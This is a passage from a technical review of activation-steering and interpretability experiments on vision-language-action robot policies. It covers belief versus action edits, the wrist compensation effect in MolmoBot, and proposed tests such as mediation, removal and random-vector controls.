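Images were essential in all six models. For example, ACT's success rate at passing a cube between two arms fell from 100% to 10% when the researchers masked one part of the image. To find out what the activations encode, they recorded activations from $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert during one task and copied them into a run on another task in a different scene. The robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect.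 The rate was also above 96% in OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, but only 52% in SmolVLA and 57% in GR00T.

They repeated this on a real arm, copying between a task with a soft toy and one with blocks. The arm switched to the recorded task in 44 of 52 runs, compared with none of 49 without copying and one of 48 with random vectors. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 runs. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as positions in the workspace rather than as actions on objects.

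This conclusion may overstate what happens in ordinary operation. The researchers replaced the activations at all 50 action positions in two of the expert's last layers, at every step. Those activations are close to finished commands, so it isn't surprising that the arm repeated a recorded movement regardless of the scene. The tests with empty instructions are better evidence of how the policies normally choose a task.

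A language-derived direction might work at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues restored the choice of goal without an instruction in four of the five VLAs by editing the VLM's activations at those positions. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not help. The task vectors that Luo and colleagues transferred from text to images also acted at a text token.

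### Reading and steering from one representation

Many of the quantities that a researcher might want to read or control in a robot depend on what the robot does next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory in which a researcher can use the same activations to predict such a quantity and to steer it.

Let $\lambda(x)$ be the model's activation in state $x$, $u$ a planned sequence of actions and $\psi$ a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. The theory predicts that its value after the actions is

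$$\psi(\text{after } u) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(u).$$

An ordinary probe has one fixed direction, but here the direction $\gamma(u)$ depends on the actions. Jeong and colleagues compute it from the signature of the action sequence, a list of integrals that describes how the commands develop over time. The first terms give the total of each command. Later terms reflect the order of the commands, which matters because driving forward and then turning leads to a different place than turning and then driving forward. They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, activations can have this property to any desired accuracy, but not that training produces such activations.

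For steering, the theory assumes an idealised policy. Moving its activation by $\alpha$ along the right direction changes the probability of each action sequence to

$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi(u)\, e^{\alpha\psi(\text{after } u)}.$$

Suppose a robot is equally likely to raise a mug by 0, 1 or 2 cm, so the expected height is 1 cm. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, which raises the expected height to about 1.6 cm. A larger $\alpha$ raises it further by shifting more probability towards the higher movements, but never above 2 cm, because steering only changes the probabilities of movements the robot could already make. The right direction also depends on the state, so a single fixed vector may not work everywhere.

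Jeong and colleagues tested both predictions on OpenVLA-OFT in a simulated task with a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug. They used the activations just before the action head, the small network that converts them into commands. A probe that took account of the planned actions predicted the mugs' movement with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98 on new episodes.

The steering directions tested had very different effects. The table gives the median change in each quantity, in millimetres, when steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive.

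| Quantity to increase | Probe and action head | Probe of planned actions alone | Probe of current state | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hand | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the hand to the white mug | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The direction that works best combines the probe with the derivative of the action head, which describes how a small change in the activations changes the commands. It steadily increased the intended quantity in 138 of 140 states. Steering with the probe of the current state often moved the quantity the wrong way, although the probe estimated the mugs' positions well. The combined direction's success isn't surprising, because it includes information about how to change the commands. The result supports the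 theory as a method of control, but it is weaker evidence about whether the earlier layers use one representation for perceiving the mug and moving it.

In another test, the researchers steered the robot repeatedly for 2.4 seconds as it approached the mugs. The robot had been told to put both mugs on plates, and it normally went to the white one first. With steering towards the white mug, the hand ended 9 cm from it, compared with 11.8 cm without steering and 20 cm with steering away. With steering towards the yellow-and-white mug, the hand ended 24.1 cm from that mug, compared with 26.9 cm without steering. This steering changed the robot's path and pace, but the robot still headed for the white mug.

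Buurmeijer and colleagues, by contrast, could change which object a robot picked up. Without steering, their policy chose each object about half the time, while OpenVLA-OFT clearly favored the white mug. They also intervened inside the VLM, before the action expert generated the commands. Jeong and colleagues intervened just before the action head, where the model may already have chosen the mug. Either difference could explain the results. Testing both intervention points on the same policy, one that chooses each object about equally often without steering, would help separate the two explanations.

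### From robot arms to navigation

Navigation models choose a route through a building from camera images and written directions. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied four such models, which output commands to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. They blurred parts of the images, changed words in the instructions and corrupted the stored images of earlier views, then measured how the planned path changed. The models were sensitive to all three inputs. The robot arms, by contrast, could often do without an instruction. The difference may arise because a view of a corridor rarely shows where the robot is supposed to go.

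Makowski and colleagues steered the models with value vectors and with differences of means. Their version of the value-vector method also gives negative weights to vectors for the opposite concept. They report that concepts from the original VLMs remain after navigation training and can still be used to steer the models. They also report that, without further training, vectors for abstract behaviours improved navigation in real settings unlike the training data.

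Navigation is in one respect an easier test of word-derived directions than controlling a robot arm. Navigation models can express their commands in words, such as "move forward", so a vector that decodes to "forward" may just make that output more likely. With a robot arm, the meaning of "slow" has to affect the numbers that control the arm's movement.

Other methods replace the single vector with a more flexible intervention. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares successful and failed attempts at a task to find a subspace that matters for success, then uses it to steer activations. DiMaS learns to map one distribution of activations onto another. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory to calculate the intervention.

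### What the movements do not reveal

The main results of all these steering experiments concern what the robot did or would have done. A "slow" vector might slow an arm by making the cup seem closer or by favouring small commands, and the arm could move the same way in both cases. The experiments therefore don't distinguish a belief edit, which changes the policy's estimate of the state of the world, from an action edit, which changes only its commands.

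Probes could help show whether steering the arm also changes the perceived distance to the cup, but the way Buurmeijer and colleagues use them can't answer that question. Their method chooses the steering vector so that the probe's prediction falls within the desired range, which guarantees a changed prediction at that layer. They would need a separate measure of the perceived distance, such as a probe in a later layer that wasn't used to choose the vector.

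## Changing what a robot believes and changing what it commands

A steering vector that changes a robot's estimate of its own position can move the robot in the opposite direction to the edit. Suppose a vector makes a policy overestimate how far the robot's wrist has turned. The policy then turns the wrist less than it should to reach the target angle, or even turns it back. A vector that changed the command would instead turn the wrist the way the experimenter intended. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, an October 2026 preprint, distinguishes belief edits, like the first, from action edits, like the second, and calls the movement against a belief edit the compensation effect.

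The researchers tested both kinds of edit in MolmoBot, a VLA that picks up objects with a robot arm. MolmoBot combines a VLM called Molmo2-4B with an action expert that generates commands by removing noise, much like the one in $\pi_0$ (*MolmoB0T*, 2026). The VLM receives the instruction and pictures from two cameras but no joint readings, so it has to infer the arm's position from the pictures. The action expert receives the joint readings. Each of its 36 layers also receives input from the VLM layer at the same depth, but the VLM receives no input from the action expert.

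### Why no single vector rotates the wrist

To find out how MolmoBot represents the angle of its wrist, the researchers turned the wrist joint of a simulated arm through its full range, from −172.8° to +172.8°, and kept the other joints still. They recorded the activations in layer 9 of the action expert at 39 angles. These activations traced an open arc. The wrist poses at the two ends of the range are only about 14° apart, but their activations are far from each other.

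The likely reason is that the action expert receives the angle as an ordinary number, and −172.8 is far from +172.8. In another test, the researchers turned the simulated joint past its physical limit. After a full turn, the pictures were identical to those at the start, and the VLM's activations had returned to their starting point, but the action expert's activations had not.

On a curve, the vector that advances the angle depends on where the activation is. Suppose the curve is an arc of a circle with radius one. Turning from 0° to 20° moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0.94, 0.34), a change of (−0.06, 0.34). At 90°, the activation is (0, 1), and adding the same vector gives (−0.06, 1.34). This advances the angle by less than 3° and mainly pushes the activation off the arc.

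Language models have the same problem with curved representations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. When they moved the activation in a straight line, the model's answer jumped between non-adjacent days. When they moved it along a curve fitted to ordinary activations, the answer passed through the days in order.

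For MolmoBot's wrist, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They forced some of those numbers to lie on a circle, so that a rotation by 20° is the same operation at every angle. To edit the wrist angle, they compressed the current activation and reconstructed it twice, with and without rotating its point on the circle. They then subtracted the unrotated reconstruction from the rotated one and added the result to the current activation. On test sweeps, one degree on the circle corresponded to one degree of real rotation.

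### The wrist turns against the edit

The researchers applied a single edit of ±20° or ±40° in the middle of a run and looked at the next eight actions. Across seven scenes, the policy commanded 0.33 ± 0.08 degrees of rotation in the opposite direction for each degree written. They then repeated the edit every time the policy planned new actions, for 32 steps in six scenes. Compared with unedited runs, the wrist turned in the opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle.

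A simple example shows why the sign is reversed. Suppose the wrist is at 0°, the goal is 90°, and the policy closes a third of the remaining gap each time it plans. Without an edit, it first turns the wrist by 30°. An edit that adds 30° to the policy's estimate of the wrist angle makes the gap appear to be only 60°, so the policy turns the wrist by 20°. The edit changes the movement by −10°, or −0.33° per degree of edit. The table continues the example with the edit held in place.

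| Number of plans carried out | True angle without edit | True angle with edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 20° | −10° |
| 2 | 50° | 33° | −17° |
| 3 | 63° | 42° | −21° |
| 4 | 72° | 48° | −24° |
| Many | 90° | 60° | −30° |

The policy stops at a true angle of 60° because its estimate is 90°. The difference between the two angles equals the written angle, with the opposite sign.

MolmoBot's response has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is stronger than in the example. After 32 steps, or four plans of eight actions, the example gives 0.8 times the written angle, and it never gives more than 1.0. MolmoBot's higher values could mean that the policy overshoots or that the edit shifts the estimate by more than the written angle. The size of the single response is also hard to interpret, because the researchers added the edit only in the last of the ten denoising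 steps, when the actions were nearly finished.

The edits were large, about 19% of the length of the activation, so they might have disturbed the policy in other ways. General damage is unlikely to explain the main result, because positive edits turned the wrist one way and negative edits turned it the other. However, the researchers relied on the edit's construction and the wrist's response to infer that the edit had changed the policy's estimate. They did not measure the estimate separately in a later layer. A direction that commands the opposite rotation could also have produced the result for single edits.

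### Working backwards from the gripper command

For the gripper, the researchers started from the command they wanted and searched for an activation that produced it. This method, pullback, comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who used it on the days of the week. They chose a sequence of outputs, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and optimised the activations until the model produced it. The resulting path was closer than a straight line to the curve that ordinary activations lie on, although the optimisation didn't require this.

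In MolmoBot, the researchers searched for a vector $\delta$ to add in layer 32 of the action expert. The policy plans 16 actions at a time, each consisting of a gripper command $g$ and seven joint angles $a$. With bars for averages over the plan, the search minimised

$$\overline{(g - g^*)^2} + 300\,\overline{(a - a_0)^2} + 3000\,\overline{(\Delta a)^2} + 0.0001\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

The first term pushes the gripper command towards its target $g^*$, which is +1 for closing and −1 for opening. The second keeps the joints at their current angles $a_0$, the third penalises changes between consecutive actions, and the last keeps the vector short. The model's weights stayed fixed.

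The researchers repeated this search 1,666 times, at moments shortly before and after the robot grasped an object. A single direction, the first principal component, accounted for about 70% of the variance among the resulting vectors. An activation's position along this direction predicted the gripper command nearly as well as the whole activation did.

The search selected the vectors for flipping the gripper command, so it isn't surprising that they do. Their similarity to one another and their match with the policy's ordinary activations are more informative. The vectors for closing point from the activations with an open gripper towards those with a closed one, and the vectors for opening point the other way, although the search used only the commands and not these two groups. In layer 9, one direction also dominated and could flip the gripper, but the vectors did not point from one group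 to the other.

Steering along the main direction alone also moved the arm joints more than the full vectors did, and adding further components removed this extra movement. Some of the extra movement may not be a side effect of steering, because the measure counts any movement away from the current pose, including movement the policy had already planned. This also means that the search rewarded the full vectors for stopping the arm, so they do more than change the gripper.

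The researchers examined the planned commands without carrying them out. The experiment shows that a vector can reverse the gripper command in the plan, but not that the robot would successfully grasp or release an object.

### Readable but no longer steerable

The researchers also searched for gripper vectors in the VLM. They found vectors that worked in early layers, but by layer 28 these flipped the command no more often than a control vector did. A linear probe could still read the gripper command from the later layers, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 at layer 20.

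This failure is more informative than a probe direction's failure would be, because the pullback search could choose any vector. It suggests that no single vector added to all the VLM's tokens at that depth can easily control the gripper. However, there were only 29 usable edits per layer, and the search may have missed a vector that works.

The architecture may explain this. The action expert's early and middle layers take input from earlier VLM layers, so an edit in layer 28 can affect only the action expert's last few layers. The preceding layers may already have determined the gripper command.

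Earlier in the network, a direction in the VLM can influence the commands. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on the VLM activations of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST to predict the commanded vertical movement. As they added more of the probe direction, the average vertical command changed steadily. The effect was weaker in later layers, perhaps partly because the activation vectors there are longer, so adding a fixed vector changes them less. This result doesn't conflict with the compensation effect, because the probes predicted a command rather than the current height.

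### Two directions for one distance

MolmoBot represents a single quantity, the distance to the target, along two nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers moved objects to different places in simulated rooms and recorded nearly 68,000 activations from layer 21 of the VLM. They trained one probe to estimate distances of 15 to 70 cm, treating anything closer as 15 cm, and a second to estimate distances below 15 cm, treating anything farther away as 15 cm. The paper calls the first the metre ruler and the second the centimetre ruler.

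The cosine between the two directions was 0.04. Noise lowers this figure, since two copies of the same probe trained on different halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.23. Dividing 0.04 by 0.23 gives a rough corrected cosine of 0.17, which still puts the directions about 80 degrees apart. The method alone doesn't explain the low cosine, since the two probes had a cosine of 0.95 on artificial activations that encoded distance along one direction.

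As further evidence, the researchers removed 32 directions that carried information about large distances from the activations. The $R^2$ for those distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while the $R^2$ for small distances stayed at 0.71. Removing the directions for small distances had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a single direction with limited numerical precision could not easily represent both the approach and the grasp, but they did not test this explanation.

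The split complicates the idea of a vector for "near". In a simplified version, the model stores a distance as a pair of numbers, one for each ruler:

| True distance | Metre ruler | Centimetre ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 50 | 15 |
| 20 cm | 20 | 15 |
| 10 cm | 15 | 10 |
| 5 cm | 15 | 5 |

The change from 50 to 20 cm is (−30, 0), while the change from 10 to 5 cm is (0, −5). Adding the first vector to the representation of a cup at 10 cm gives (−15, 10), a combination that no real distance produces. A vector from pictures of distant cups could therefore have little effect, or an unpredictable effect, on the final centimetres of a grasp. The researchers did not steer along either ruler, so how the arm would respond is unknown.

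Other spatial quantities had simpler representations. The positions of the gripper and the target each occupied three dimensions, as expected for a point in space, and straight paths through the room stayed nearly straight in the activations. One probe was enough to read the direction from the gripper to the target at all distances.

### Which results reappeared on real robots

The researchers repeated some of the analyses on recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset, using $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA, MolmoAct2. The two rulers for distance appeared in both models and were more distinct than in MolmoBot, which was trained on simulated data. The recordings don't include the true positions of objects, so the researchers measured distance from the gripper to the place where it later grasped something.

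Pullback also worked on the planned commands. Steering along one direction flipped the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts. That direction accounted for 59% of the variance among the vectors in $\pi_{0.5}$ but only 31% in MolmoAct2, so the gripper command is less clearly one-dimensional in MolmoAct2. As in MolmoBot, steering along that direction alone moved the arm joints more than steering with the full vectors did.

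The evidence for the open wrist arc is weaker. The real wrist turned only from −79° to +84°, less than half a circle, and activations on a complete circle would also have traced an open arc over that range. In $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert, the arc was visible only when the researchers fixed the starting noise and looked at an intermediate denoising step.

The paper also reports that the representations are similar across the three models, but notes that its method creates part of this similarity. For each quantity, the method fits every model's activations to the same labels before comparing them.

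These tests did not cover the compensation effect. Recordings can't show how a robot would respond to an edit, because the next image always comes from the original run. The evidence that a policy compensates for a false wrist angle therefore comes from one model in simulation.

### What the direction of movement reveals

The paper describes compensation as the general response to belief edits, but whether the robot moves with or against the edit should depend on what the belief is about. Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup at 50 cm. If it overestimates its hand's position by 5 cm, the gap to the cup appears smaller and the hand stops at 45 cm, against the edit. If it overestimates the cup's position by 5 cm, the gap appears larger and the hand goes to 55 cm, in the same direction as the edit.

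*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) gives an argument for the case of the cup. If the reading of an object's position is wrong by the same amount throughout a run, the policy receives exactly the inputs it would receive if the object were at the false position, until the gripper touches the object. A competent policy should therefore follow the false position about as closely as a real one. The argument concerns errors in the input, and an edit to the activations would have the same effect only if it changed every part of the computation that depends on the object's position.

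A mistaken estimate of the stage of a task may also change the command directly. MolmoBot normally receives the current picture from each camera and one from eight steps earlier. When the researchers replaced the earlier picture with a copy of the current one, the arm appeared to have stopped. Doing this while the robot was reaching for an object raised the share of gripper-closing actions by 43 percentage points and made a probe more likely to classify the activations as "grasp". A plausible reason is that, in the training data, the arm usually stops before the gripper closes.

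Changes in the estimated stage can't explain all of the effect. While the robot was putting an object down, the repeated picture lowered the share of closing commands by 68 percentage points, but the probe usually still classified the activations as "place". An apparent stop may therefore affect the gripper without first changing the estimated stage.

A reversed movement doesn't prove that steering changed the policy's belief either. When Jeong and colleagues steered with their current-state probe, quantities also moved the wrong way. But they added the probe just before the action head, where it may have produced the wrong command without changing what the policy estimated.

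Steering along a direction that represents perception can thus change how the robot moves, because the policy acts on the altered perception to reach its goal. Sometimes the robot moves in the opposite direction to the perceived change. If adding a vector turns the wrist anticlockwise, the vector may represent a command to turn anticlockwise or a false estimate that the wrist is too far clockwise. Directions taken from words such as "slow" are similarly ambiguous.

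After a belief edit, the wrist should stop turning back once the false estimate matches the goal, whereas a vector that directly commands a rotation could keep turning the wrist for as long as it is applied. MolmoBot's wrist turned back by about the amount expected from a belief edit, but a direct command could have produced the same total rotation in 32 steps.

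## What would show that one direction governs perception and action

When MolmoBot's wrist turned in the opposite direction to an edit, the movement alone couldn't show whether the edit had changed the robot's estimate of its wrist angle or its command to the wrist. To show that one direction governs both perception and action, researchers would have to measure both while applying the same vector and rule out several other explanations. The table lists seven tests and the rival explanation each addresses.

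| Test | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | Derives the direction once from examples that differ only in what the robot sees and once from examples that differ only in what it does, then tries each on the other output | The vector is a blend of two unrelated directions |
| One injection | Adds one vector at one layer and measures the report and the action at several strengths | The two effects need different vectors or strengths |
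| Predicted signs | States in advance which way each output should change | The researcher explains any change after the fact |
| Removal | Deletes the direction and checks whether both outputs get worse | The model doesn't normally use the direction |
| Mediation | Adds the vector while holding the perceptual estimate at its unsteered value | The vector moves the arm by a route that bypasses perception |
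| Controls | Adds random vectors of equal length and vectors for unrelated concepts, and checks whether the vector merely promotes a word | Any disturbance, or a push towards certain outputs, has the same effect |
| New settings | Repeats the experiment with other scenes, tasks and models | The effect is an accident of one setting |

### A cup 40 cm away

In this hypothetical example, a robot's hand is 40 cm from a cup. When the robot is told to reach for the cup, its hand covers half the estimated distance per second, so it starts at 20 cm/s. When the robot is told to back away until its hand is 60 cm from the cup, the hand covers half the remaining gap per second, so it starts at 10 cm/s.

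The experimenter has a "near" vector derived only from pictures. Each unit of strength lowers the robot's answer to "How far away is the cup?" by 10 cm, so at a strength of 2 the answer is 20 cm. The effect on the arm depends on how the model works inside:

- With separate directions, the arm takes its speed from some other signal, and the vector doesn't affect it.
- In a chain, the arm's speed follows the estimated distance.
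- With a common source, the vector represents something like caution. It shortens the estimate and separately halves the speed of every movement.

| Measurement at strength 2 | No steering | Separate directions | Chain | Common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the distance | 40 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Speed when reaching | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| Speed when backing away | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 20 cm/s | 5 cm/s |
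| Speed when reaching, estimate held at 40 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s | 10 cm/s |

The one-injection test in the first two rows rules out separate directions but can't distinguish a chain from a common source. The third row adds a predicted sign for the change in speed. A robot that perceives the cup as closer should back away faster, while a cautious robot should make every movement more slowly.

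The last row is the mediation test. Its result is the share of the effect on the arm that remains when the estimate can't change:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\text{change in speed with the estimate held}}{\text{change in speed without holding it}}$$

This fraction is 0/(−10), or zero, in the chain and (−10)/(−10), or 100%, with a common source. A real model could fall in between. If the arm slowed from 20 to 17 cm/s with the estimate held fixed, the fraction would be (−3)/(−10), so 30% of the effect would bypass the estimate and 70% would depend on it.

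These predictions apply only to a vector derived from pictures alone. A vector derived from ordinary recordings could blend one direction for "near" with another for "slow", and these two separate directions would then produce the common-source result in every row. The experimenter therefore also needs to derive the vector from two sources.

### Separating what the robot sees from what it does

Suppose an experimenter derives one vector from pictures of near and far cups and another from slow and fast movements. If the directions are separate, each vector affects only its own output. If the model's distance estimate influences its movement in a chain, the picture vector slows the arm, but the movement vector doesn't change the model's answer about distance, because it enters after the estimate. Transfer in both directions is expected only if the two outputs have a common source and the slow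 and fast examples also differ in caution. An experimenter who required transfer in both directions would therefore reject a real chain.

The cosine between the two vectors is weaker evidence than the transfer, because Xing and colleagues' story and face vectors had similar effects despite low cosines between them. Noise also lowers cosines, so the measured cosine needs to be compared with a ceiling, such as the cosine between two vectors computed from different halves of the same data.

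Suitable examples are hard to find in ordinary recordings, but a simulator can create them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* moved both the arm and the object so that their horizontal positions varied almost independently. It used a similar method for contact. A classifier could tell with 91.3% accuracy, from MolmoBot's activations, whether the gripper was touching the object, but contact usually happens at a particular stage of the task, so the classifier might have been detecting the stage. The researchers therefore moved the object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp, and the classifier still did well above chance. The same approach could place a cup near a fast arm and far from a slow one.

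Comparing examples that differ only in the action may also fail to give a movement vector for the VLM. Some policies can produce different movements from the same picture and instruction because the action expert starts from random noise. But in a design like MolmoBot's, the VLM receives nothing from the action expert, so its activations would be identical for both movements. The movement vector would have to come from the expert, which can't answer questions. A model that produces words and commands with the same layers, as in OpenVLA's design, would allow a fairer comparison if it can still answer questions after robot training.

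### Measuring the report and the movement together

No published experiment appears to have measured both a robot's report of what it perceives and its movement under the same steering vector. One obstacle is that many robot policies, such as $\pi_0$, have no working text output.

In the closest case, Zhou added a fear direction to a VLM that described damaged buildings and then judged their safety. Of the 65 verdicts, 40 changed, 38 of them towards greater severity. The direction affected both the descriptions and the verdicts, but a verdict, unlike a movement, doesn't change what the model sees next.

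Both measurements have to be made at the same steering strength. Zeng and colleagues used different ranges of strength for text and images. That was reasonable for testing whether a vector can work in both, but it wouldn't show that one injection changes both. The test also needs more than one strength, because effects can level off. Jeong and colleagues first tested their theory on a simulated vehicle with 671 possible action sequences. Steering it sideways raised its expected sideways position from zero to 0.134 at a strength of 4 and 0.255 at 8, but the effect levelled off at 0.688. A robot's answer and its movement might level off at different strengths.

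Steering at several strengths also allows a stricter comparison with real distances. In a chain, a robot that answers "20 cm" under steering should move about as fast as it does when the cup really is 20 cm away. The common source in the invented example was set up to match this, but there would be no particular reason for a common source in a real model to match it at every strength.

The test should also add the vector at several layers and measure both the answer and the movement at each. In MolmoBot's VLM, the target's position becomes readable from the instruction and final tokens between layers 12 and 21, and it appears in the action expert from layer 18. A vector added after the expert has received the position might change the answer without changing the movement. An experimenter who tried only a late layer could mistake this for evidence that perception and action use separate directions.

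### Why the signs need predicting

Without a prediction, a researcher can treat nearly any movement as support for the claim. If the arm moves in the direction of the edit, the researcher can call it control, and if it moves the other way, compensation for a false belief.

Jeong and colleagues' mug experiment, the robot experiment most like the cup example, shows the difficulty. When they steered with a probe of the current state, several quantities moved the wrong way, which could mean either compensation or a wrong command. Predicting the effect on each task, such as faster backing away but slower reaching, would help tell these apart.

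Zhou's results are mixed on this test. Adding and subtracting the fear direction moved the verdicts opposite ways, as expected, but the total damage in the reports rose in both cases.

### Directions that can be read but have little effect

A probe can find a direction that predicts a variable almost perfectly but gives poor control over it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models that decide whether to use tools. The models label each step with a heading, such as reasoning, code or search. For each tool, the researchers subtracted the mean activation at the tool's headings from the mean at reasoning headings. Adding this vector should make the model less likely to use that tool.

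In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But on held-out maths problems, the model still made 1.235 tool calls per problem when steered along the probe's direction, compared with only 0.235 when steered along the difference of means. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had much weaker effects than the difference of means. The direction that best separated the headings was therefore not the best one for changing the model's decision.

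A simple curve shows one way in which reading and control can diverge. Suppose a model represents a quantity $t$ as

$$\varphi(t) = (t, \cos t, \sin t).$$

Suppose a model represents a quantity $t$ with the activation $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$, which traces a helix as $t$ changes. A probe can read $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate. At $t = 0$ the activation is (0, 1, 0), and at $t = 1.57$ it is about (1.57, 0, 1). Adding (1.57, 0, 0) to the first activation gives (1.57, 1, 0). The probe now reads 1.57, but the other two coordinates still have their values for $t = 0$. If later layers use only those two coordinates, the output won't change.

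A similar gap exists in robots. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models that control simulated robots following a person. A bump sometimes turned the robot so that the person disappeared from view, and the robot then had to turn back. Probes on the activations just before the action could read which way the bump had turned the robot. In one model, this information arrived through the model's own planned turn.

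To test whether the models used this information, the researchers rendered each bump again with left and right reversed, then copied activations from the reversed run into the original one. Copying the whole activation at this position reproduced 73% to 100% of the reversal's effect on the robot's turn, while copying only the component along the probe's direction reproduced less than 3%. Steering along that direction never increased the corrective turn.

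Zlotnikov and colleagues tested only a linear direction, so the robots could still use the information in a nonlinear or more distributed form. But the result does show that a direction isn't a good candidate for shared control just because it gives good readings at the point of decision.

### Removing a direction

Removing a direction means deleting the component of the activation that lies along it:

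$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

Removing a direction from an activation differs from subtracting a fixed steering vector. If the activation contains 2 units of the direction, removal leaves none, while subtracting 5 units leaves −3. Removal therefore tests whether the model depends on the value that is normally there, while subtraction tests whether it responds to an unusual value.

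If one direction governs both perception and action, removing the "near" direction should make the robot's answers less accurate and impair how it slows down near the cup. When Zlotnikov and colleagues erased the probe's direction in their robots, the share of corrective turns changed by at most one percentage point, which is more evidence that the robots made little use of that direction.

If removing a direction has no effect, the direction may still be relevant, because the model may have another copy of the information. MolmoBot represents long and short distances along separate directions, so removing only the long-distance direction could leave its final approach to the cup unchanged.

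A drop in accuracy can also be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues added and removed their vector for web searches while Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that required current information. Adding it reduced average tool calls from 2.05 to 1.50 and lowered accuracy from 56% to 45%. Removing it increased tool calls to 3.87 but lowered accuracy to 44%, almost the same drop. Similarly, if removing a direction made a robot less accurate at both describing and reaching for a cup, that would not establish that the direction represented distance. To support that claim, the removal should cause specific errors, such as a failure to distinguish near from far, and removing a random direction that carries as much variance should not cause them.

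### Holding the estimate in place

When Zhou held the damage report fixed, only 5.6% of the fear direction's effect remained. This is the clearest mediation test so far. The pipeline made it easy, because the photographs could affect the verdict only through the written report.

Most robot policies have no such bottleneck. If an experimenter asks about the distance in a separate run, fixing the answer at "40 cm" wouldn't affect the run that moves the arm. To hold the internal distance estimate constant in that run, the experimenter would have to restore it at a layer after the injection.

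The correct value also changes as the robot moves. If steering makes the hand stop 10 cm farther from the cup than usual, the estimate from an earlier, unsteered run would be wrong for the new position, and restoring it would introduce an error. At each step, the experimenter should therefore run the model on the current picture without the vector, record the estimate, and put it into the steered run.

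Some policies do produce a report before choosing an action. Zlotnikov and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Uni-NaVid, a policy with 7 billion parameters, to first state how the robot had moved and which side the person was on. Swapping left and right in these statements reversed the robot's first turn in 68% to 84% of events. With the person out of view, reversing the direction of the bump changed the stated direction of motion in more than half of the events, and the turn changed only when the statement did.

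This is good evidence that the statement affects the action, but weaker evidence about how policies work without such training, especially since one version was penalised in training for repeating the same turn after the statement was reversed. The intervention also changed words, not a steering direction. But an experimenter could use the same model for a joint test by adding a vector before the statement, measuring the statement and the turn, and then repeating the run with the original statement in place.

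### Dormant paths

Replacing part of an activation can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The output changes as if the experimenter had changed a feature, but the intervention combines a component that can't affect the output with a dormant component that can.

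Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 when the cup is far and 1 when it is near, but no later layer uses it. The second would slow the arm if it became positive, but it is always zero. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) for far cups and (1, 0) for near ones, and the difference between them has no effect on the arm.

Now the experimenter patches the component along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the near run into the far run:

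$$(-1, 0) + \left[(1, 0) \cdot v - (-1, 0) \cdot v\right]v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the arm slows down as if the cup were near. Patching either coordinate alone would have done nothing, because the first doesn't affect the arm and the second is zero in both runs. The effect comes from the diagonal direction, which mixes the two.

Steering with a difference of means would avoid the illusion in this example, since the vector would be (2, 0). The illusion is a greater risk for directions that researchers find by searching for a change in the output. In layer 32 of MolmoBot's action expert, the vectors that flipped the gripper pointed between the activations for open and closed grippers, which suggests that they followed a difference the model normally uses. The vectors in layer 9 didn't, so a partly dormant path is harder to rule out there. The main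 direction in that layer could still be used to read the gripper command, though.

The illusion can also affect mediation tests, because restoring a distance estimate is itself a patch and could return the arm to its normal speed through a dormant path. A common source that affects the estimate and the speed separately would then look like a chain in which the estimate controls the speed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that such patches need additional evidence. It would help to check whether the restored component varies in ordinary runs and whether removing it impairs the movement.

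### Random vectors and output words

Random vectors need to have the same length as the steering vector. When Jin and colleagues tried to steer a robot towards red or yellow chips, they used a coefficient of 10 for both the colour vectors and the random ones, which gives disturbances of equal size only if the vectors are equally long. Vectors for unrelated concepts are also useful controls, because they come from real activations and may disturb a model more than random vectors do. Zhou used both kinds of control, and both had much smaller effects than the fear direction.

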